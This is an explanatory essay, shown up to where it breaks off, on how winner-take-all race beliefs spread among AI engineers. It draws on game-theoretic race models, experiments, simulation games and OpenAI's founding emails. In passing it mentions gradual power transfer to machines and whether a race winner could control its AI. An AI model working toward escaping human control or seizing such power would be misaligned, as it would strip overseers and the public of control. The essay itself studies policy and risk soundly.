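# How winner-take-all beliefs spread among AI engineers and shape their views on safety

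## What winner-take-all and race beliefs are

The winner-take-all belief about artificial intelligence is that the first company or country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain most of the benefit or power it brings, and keep it. People who hold this belief often use a race framing, describing AI development as a contest with a finish line. In the United States, many add a national-security framing, in which the rival is China and the prize is the country's safety or power. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*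 (2026), which argues against racing.

The belief also circulates among the people who build AI. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has had long off-the-record talks with researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Sun asked them why they build something that many of them think could do great harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Sun combined many of these conversations into one voice to describe a common line of reasoning. It starts from the belief that somebody is going to build AGI, and "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." An engineer at Anthropic may be really worried, but reasons that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. The engineer concludes that it is better to stay because "I could help make it go better". Sun adds that the engineer also thinks they might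 as well have a financial stake in the future.

### Four claims

Getting from "someone will build this" to "so it had better be us", and from there to "so we should hurry", takes four claims:

1. There is a race.
2. The first to finish keeps the prize.
3. A rival's win would be very bad.
4. Therefore we should go faster.

Sun's engineer asserts that there is a race and hints that a rival would do a worse job. This reasoning would hold even if winning the race didn't bring lasting control of the market. For example, a person could join a lab to make its products a little safer while expecting ten labs to share the market forever. So talk of a race is, on its own, weak evidence of a winner-take-all belief.

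Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, objects that calling it a race assumes a finish line, a winner and a loser before anyone has shown that they exist. Whether there is a race also depends on which competitors are meant. Few people doubt that the American labs compete fiercely with each other, but it is less clear that countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

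People fear a rival's win for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the rival will be careless and cause an accident. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described this fear among the staff there in a post that Calcalist quoted in *Gambling with our lives*: "they believe no one else will act responsibly". The other is that the rival will build the system safely and then use it badly, for instance to entrench an authoritarian state. The value gap measures this second fear. It is how much worse a person thinks the outcome would be if a rival won safely than if their own side did. Safety rules that everyone can check would ease the fear of carelessness but do little about a value gap.

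Someone who accepts that there is a race, a lasting prize and a bad rival can still oppose going faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject racing even after granting, for the sake of argument, nearly all of the racers' assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it lets a country dominate the others, that national security depends on who gets there first, and that somebody else is racing. Their first reason is that several dangers remain even for the winner. A country could build an AGI that does exactly what its operators intend and still face a preventive attack from a frightened rival, misuse by whoever gets hold of the system, or a slow, unplanned transfer of power to machines.

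Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, with made-up payoffs where only the order matters. If neither races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing pays better whatever the other side does. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for its extra dangers. Racing still pays better, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so this change alone cannot support their conclusion. Their argument relies mainly on the claim that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival races. They say they are unsure what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. Someone who thought a mutual race was worse than losing outright would put its payoff below 0, which would make holding back the better response even to a rival that races. Much therefore depends on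 how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a catastrophe.

Real people also accept some of these claims without accepting the others. Coxon writes that labs are "locked in a race" and that coming systems will "acquire real power and resources", but wants agreements between labs to slow the pace. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, one anonymous participant cites "winner-take-all dynamics", a premise also used to argue for racing, as a reason to think the harm from competition will be severe.

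A person can also want AI to advance quickly without expecting a single winner, because cures for diseases would come sooner or because safety researchers learn more from stronger models. Sun found that hope for a much better world was probably the more common motive among lab researchers.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In its strongest form, the belief is that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". A company could take most of the revenue in its industry for thirty years without coming close to that. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on how far behind the rivals are at the time. The EA Forum's entry on the term (2020) points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in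 the year 1000 might not be enough today.

In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post, readers of Bostrom argued about how a small group could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would have a modest fraction of world output. (Labs have grown far past a billion dollars since then, so they would now need a smaller multiple.) Christiano thought a sudden change in what counts as valuable was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The same change would not matter much if it came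 slowly. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would lead to a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Three grounds for expecting one winner

People reach the winner-take-all belief by at least three routes, through markets, an intelligence explosion and military power. Each comes with its own doubts.

The most ordinary argument for winner-take-all beliefs is about markets. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a product with many users yields data, and the best researchers go where the best models are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues from network effects, data advantages and the concentration of talent that the first firm to reach advanced capabilities may capture the entire market. If so, a firm should speed up whether or not its competitors hold back, because it can win the whole market if they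 do and will be driven out of the market if they don't and it falls behind.

In a pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The evidence so far points the other way. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, June 2026) describes Chinese labs as trailing American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost. Followers can train cheaply on the outputs of a leader's model, and if each further advance at the frontier costs more than the last, catching up is easier than pulling away. It is still a bit early to reject the prediction, since the later cycles have barely begun.

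An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration that may follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. Essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rely on versions of this idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would happen. Progress is now limited by the number and ability of human researchers. Once AI does most of the research, that limit disappears, and each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Whoever reaches this point first, even by a little, pulls further and further ahead.

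Suppose a follower makes the same progress as the leader, three months later. The delay stays the same, but the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. Three months of progress might mean a slightly better chatbot in a calm year, but in the middle of an explosion it might be the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones. In this simple picture, the follower still catches up to any given level eventually, so the leader's advantage is temporary unless it uses those three months to stop the follower. Real followers may have less computing power, which lengthens the delay, or may steal the leader's model, which shortens it.

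Military power is the usual explanation for that step. Amadori and colleagues list what believers expect from very advanced AI: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add the worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country with all these capabilities could shut down every other AI programme by force or threat, and its lead would then be permanent.

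A lead in AI may not be decisive or lasting. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out the best-resourced states. A lead is hard to keep when a rival state can steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any one step in capability is decisive, since a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Drexel notes that many developers of the atomic bomb expected a lasting advantage, but American nuclear dominance lasted four years.

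People with winner-take-all beliefs about AI assume that somebody will win. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect AI to cause human extinction largely agree with them about its speed and power. The two groups disagree about whether the winner will be able to control what it has built.

### Who counts as an AI engineer

The phrase "AI engineer" covers three groups that are easy to confuse. Frontier-lab staff build the most capable systems, and Sun stresses how few researchers they include. Published researchers are a much larger group, and most work outside those labs. Software engineers are a larger group still, and most have never trained a large model.

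Most surveys reach published researchers or software engineers in general, and few reach many frontier-lab staff. Rendall and colleagues call the 2,778 respondents to a 2023 survey "leading experts", but the survey's own title, *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, is more exact. The distinction matters because there is some evidence that these groups think differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers. A poll of published researchers may therefore understate how common the belief in an intelligence explosion is inside the labs, although 25 interviews can show only that the groups differ, not by how much.

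### Three attitudes, and how a belief becomes visible

If these beliefs affect views on safety, the effect should appear in what people think about slowing down, sharing information and supporting safety work.

A slowdown can be unilateral, where one lab or country slows while its rivals do not, or coordinated, where rivals slow together under terms that each can check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports the industry's standard objection, which is that a lab that slows may lose commercial leadership to a rival. This objection has much less force against a rule that binds every lab. A firm believer in winner-take-all could therefore refuse to slow alone and still campaign for a coordinated slowdown without contradiction. A survey that asks only whether AI should "slow down" will not distinguish between them.

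Someone who expects a single winner has an obvious reason to keep capability findings secret, and a weaker one to keep safety findings secret. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. A lab could do that and keep its lead. It would give up more by publishing capability findings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models an ideal case in which every lab publishes such findings at once. All of them then work from one shared frontier, no lab can pull ahead, and the race slows to the pace the labs would choose together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals also see what they release.

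Support for safety work is the hardest of the three to interpret, because almost everyone in the field professes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this professed support may not mean much. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a test is of little use to a lab that could not stop if the result were bad. Also, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. It therefore helps to ask whether a supporter of safety work would give it computing power, staff and the authority to halt a project.

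Evidence about these beliefs includes stated beliefs and public signals. A stated belief is what someone says they think. For example, after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A public signal is an act that others can see, such as signing the July 2026 employee statement. A signature shows support for the text, but people with quite different beliefs can sign it. Signals also differ in what people give up to send them. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which makes it harder to dismiss his resignation as a way of talking up the company's value.

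Coxon's account of why Anthropic races is an attributed belief, meaning one person's claim about what others think. He is the only witness, however many outlets carried the story, and he had been at Anthropic for four months. He made a sacrifice by resigning, which is good evidence that he is sincere but weaker evidence that he read his colleagues correctly. Retelling can also make an attribution stronger. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, while Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, describes the company as "believing itself the only responsible AI lab". The two claims are close, but the first is about what people expect of rivals and the second is also about what they think of themselves.

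## What models and experiments say these beliefs should lead to

Models of AI races show what a person with winner-take-all beliefs should choose, given how much they value the prize, what they think of their rivals and how dangerous they expect the technology to be. Real people may choose differently, but the models provide predictions to compare with people's actual views.

### The 2013 race model

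Most later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

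A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it is the same as the value gap. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point in the race, so μ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with skipping precautions.

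If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, and each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the value gap, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and disaster is now slightly more likely if it does, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the value gap or the number of teams grows. With two teams and μ = 1, a value gap of 0.5 gives full safety, while a value gap of 1 gives a 50% chance of disaster.

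If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the only difference in capability that matters is the leader's lead over the runner-up. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the value gap e, again up to 1, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and a value gap of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, and would then have a 20% chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to cut further. With a value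 gap of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.2.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Value gap (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When capability matters a lot (μ = 2), teams that know only their own capability are also safer than teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close, which is much more common. With a small μ and a moderate value gap, knowing everyone's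 capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. At μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% when they have full information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. So an engineer could believe that AGI is a bad bet and still work for a company that has a commercial reason to race for it.

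### What this implies for sharing information

The 2013 result about knowledge depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number called decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. This is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is about what the winner can do afterwards. At zero decisiveness, chance alone determines the winner, and at infinite decisiveness, the highest score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

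They find that races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, because teams gain little by cutting corners when luck decides the winner. They also find that knowing rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than not knowing them only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with a value gap of 0.9, knowing becomes the more dangerous condition at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a team that is 0.1 ahead, in a race where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, wins about 65% of the time. Those odds are not extreme, so the dangerous region is not only a theoretical limit.

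Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957 provided accurate, public information about a close rival, and it started the space race. These examples don't test the model, since other cases might not fit as well.

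It is hard to say which condition the AI industry is in. Labs publish benchmark scores but also hold back some systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate, so two countries could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

"Sharing information" can mean at least three things, and the models treat them differently. One is telling rivals how far along you are, the subject of the results above. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging this when capability matters little and enmity is low, and discouraging it otherwise, but they add that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

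Another is sharing the methods that make AI more capable. This tends to help the laggard more, which narrows the lead, and a narrow lead makes the leader cut corners when capabilities are public. *The IAEA Solution* models a possible exception, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because the laggard stops receiving discoveries if it cheats.

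The last is sharing safety methods. The 2013 model has no separate term for these, but one is easy to add. A new technique that halves the speed teams lose by being careful has the same effect on the race as doubling μ, which lowers the risk under all three information conditions. Even teams that dislike each other benefit from lower risk. However, a lab that kept the technique to itself could go faster than its rivals at the same level of safety, so a believer in winner-take-all still has some reason not to share it.

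### A two-player example

In the 2013 model, teams can choose any level of safety, but the public debate is mostly about whether to slow down. A simpler example with two players and two choices shows how the value gap affects that decision. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Let p be a player's chance of winning, r the chance of a catastrophe and e the value gap. Catastrophe is worth 0 to both players. If there is none, the player gets 1 for winning and 1 − e for losing, so the expected payoff is:

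(1 − r)(1 − e(1 − p))

Suppose the players' choices have these effects:

- If both race, p = 0.5 and r = 0.20.
- If you race alone, p = 0.8 and r = 0.15.
- If you slow alone, p = 0.2 and r = 0.15.
- If both slow, p = 0.5 and r = 0.05.

The risk is higher when people race because they take fewer precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that they also have less time for safety research and find it harder to hold back a system they can't yet make safe.

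Three values of e give three different games:

| Value gap (e) | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

If the rival slows, slowing gives 0.95 − 0.475e and racing gives 0.85 − 0.17e, so slowing is better when the value gap, e, is below about 0.33. If the rival races, slowing gives 0.85 − 0.68e and racing gives 0.80 − 0.40e, so slowing is better when e is below about 0.18. A player should slow down whatever the rival does if e is below 0.18, race whatever the rival does if e is above 0.33, and copy the rival if e is in between.

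Both sides do better if both slow than if both race, at every value of e. The chance of winning is 0.5 in both cases, so the only difference is that a catastrophe is less likely if both slow. Even someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe gets 0.475 if both slow and 0.40 if both race.

People with winner-take-all beliefs should therefore oppose a unilateral slowdown but not a coordinated one. Someone with a value gap of 0.8 who slows alone gets 0.31 instead of 0.48, so they can reasonably refuse. The same person should welcome a deal that binds both sides, though they would be tempted to break it, since racing alone gives them 0.71 instead of 0.57. They should expect their rival to be tempted too, so we should expect them to care a lot about whether each side can check that the other is complying.

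The value gap should also matter more than belief in a race. In this example, whether you expect your rival to race changes your best choice only if your value gap is between 0.18 and 0.33. Winner-take-all belief matters because it makes the value gap bigger, since who wins matters much more if the winner rules forever than if the loser can catch up in a year. But an engineer at OpenAI who expects a permanent winner and thinks Anthropic would do just as good a job has a value gap near zero, and should be willing to slow down alone.

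One complication is that some people think they are ahead. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both raced, but a coordinated slowdown would let the rival draw level. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.80 − 0.16e from a mutual race and 0.95 − 0.475e from a mutual slowdown, where e is its value gap, so it prefers the race if e is above about 0.48. Believers who have a large value gap and think that slowing would cost them their lead should therefore oppose even a coordinated slowdown.

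The second is that people disagree about the danger. If every risk in the example were a tenth as large, the two thresholds would fall from 0.18 and 0.33 to about 0.02 and 0.03, and nearly anyone who preferred their own side would race. Two engineers with the same value gap and the same view of the prize could still disagree about slowing down because one thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Researchers could easily confuse the two causes if their survey doesn't measure perceived risk separately.

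### Could self-interest favour a moratorium?

In both the 2013 model and the example above, the worst possible payoff is 0, and a rival's victory can be just as bad. Many people think human extinction would be far worse than losing to a rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change this assumption and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest.

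Their model has two countries, and each either races or pauses. A country that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W = 1. In a catastrophe, both countries lose C, which can be larger than 1. The other two variables are the gap in capability between the countries and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

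According to the paper's formulas, two evenly matched countries in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty both race if C is below about 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption. If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In between, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less tempting when it might not lead to a win.

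So a country doesn't need to be altruistic to accept a moratorium. A country that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good should pause if it is confident that its rival will too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument without the thresholds. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is each side's best choice as long as the other cooperates. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is more cautious. In its model, countries tend to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

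*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, presents the simplest model. If nobody builds superintelligence, everybody gets a payoff of 0. A country that builds it alone benefits if it keeps control and suffers doom if it doesn't. If the chance of doom is high enough, building alone has an expected payoff below 0, so a country that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to cheat. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom only has to exceed 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

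The post also claims, correctly, that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. But even in this model, which was designed to show that a pause is possible, the worse losing is, the surer a country must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be at least 62% sure.

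Many objections to a moratorium are about this trust. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, argues that "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy, because a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion could have a decisive lead before anyone noticed. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement whom the post also quotes, adds that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison, because a country that has agreed not to build AGI has no equivalent of a nuclear arsenal held in reserve to retaliate with.

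Each side might cheat because it expects the other to, so a treaty would need good inspections. The post also says that verification and assurance are the hard part.

A laggard may also refuse to join a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. The paper calls this Subversion, and it is roughly what American opponents of a pause fear. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that the paper quotes, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

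The model's definition of "pause" is also a problem. If both countries pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk. That is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. A real pause would be less attractive if it only reduced the risk, or if it meant that nobody got the benefits for decades. A reader of the forum post made the related point that individual leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing might die waiting for it, which makes winning soon worth much more to them.

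Finally, governments may not believe C is high. Roussel and colleagues infer that perceived risk is rising from open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, but a government can set up an institute and still be unwilling to give up a lead. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the observation that the United States and China are both accelerating their investment while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Two of the Roussel paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Dung is another author. The mathematics can still be right, but the paper is better evidence that a moratorium could be rational than that one is likely.

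### Experiments with people

Models assume that people choose what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually play a race. Its 338 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research, and 44% were from South Africa. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points right away. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. Players could earn at most 2.4 points in a round, so the game was very nearly winner-take-all.

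Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of the player choosing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This resembles the middle range of the two-player example, where the best choice is to match the rival.

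The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect went in the opposite direction. Every group also faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people act less safely. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas people fear that one AI lab's mistake would hurt everyone.

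A separate question is whether hearing about a race changes what people want. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this on members of the American public, as they report in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
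- A risk article quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who wanted to compete were about as likely as anyone else to want to cooperate.

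Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did little, but that doesn't show that race messages fail to persuade people. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment compared arguments about a race and didn't test what happens when people first come to believe in one. The Hawking article also did little, which is odd because it gave the same warning about war as the Musk article. Perhaps the messenger mattered, or one of the results was due to chance.

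### Simulation games

Simulation games put people in a more realistic race but give researchers much less control. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three senior facilitators who oversaw 43 games and nearly 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

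The facilitators recalled that companies generally raced each other and often gave safety a low priority internally while emphasising it to governments. Teams agreed to slow down mostly when a government stepped in, and deception was common even then. Stealing model weights or algorithms was among the most common moves in all the games. Perhaps most relevant to winner-take-all beliefs, several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. When one side seemed about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its system.

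The facilitators' own views also changed. They became more worried about war and more accepting of China "winning", especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western countries. Such an agreement reduces the value gap in the two-player example. A player who knows the winner will leave them alone has less reason to race, even if they still expect there to be a winner.

These are facilitators' recollections, so we can't use them to determine how often each outcome happened. The designers built the game around a race and intended it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that players raced and things often went badly. The games can suggest what might happen in a race, but they are weaker evidence that there will be one.

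No published framing experiment appears to have used AI engineers as subjects. Results from the public may not apply to them, because engineers have heard these arguments many times, know more about the technology, and have careers and shares that depend on the outcome. A direct test would give randomly chosen lab staff different accounts of how close their rivals are, then ask separately about their lab slowing down alone and slowing down together with rivals.

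## Essays and founding documents that carried the beliefs

People in the AI industry have been writing about dangerous rivals since at least 2015. At first the rival was another company, but by 2024 it was usually China. Several of the writers were also among those most worried about AI safety.

### OpenAI's founding emails

In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure the technology belonged to the world. By December, they and several others had founded OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, which came out in 2024 through OpenAI's blog and Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

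Altman's first email describes a race that a rival shouldn't win. Musk also seems to have expected the race to be winner-take-all. In February 2016, Greg Brockman, another founder, asked him how much to pay recruits. Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took. He said that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

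In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a new for-profit company. Two of them, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but they told Musk that his own plan might leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Their winner-take-all belief was about as strong as such beliefs get, and they concluded from it that OpenAI should divide control. The dispute ended with Altman as chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Brockman and Sutskever also wanted speed, and two months earlier Sutskever had listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed.

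The emails also discuss China. In July 2017, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path for OpenAI from a nonprofit to a for-profit and then to a "Government project", with two question marks for the date. Musk was worried about theft, and nobody in the exchange said China might finish first.

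The founders also discussed how much risk to accept. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan to grow from about 40 people to 900 in four years, but he added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI should have a "better red than dead" outlook, borrowing a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. In the race models' terms, Brockman thought a catastrophe was much worse than losing.

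The emails' position on openness fits what the models predict for people who expect a single winner. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he wrote, sharing was good for recruitment.

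The emails show what the founders believed, but they can't explain how other engineers came to agree, because hardly anyone outside this circle could read them before 2024. The parties to a lawsuit also have reasons to publish the emails that help them. One glimpse of the wider staff comes from the day OpenAI launched, when DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was reporting good news to his main funder, but if he was right, some of the first engineers already thought of OpenAI as the responsible lab.

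### The Charter's promise

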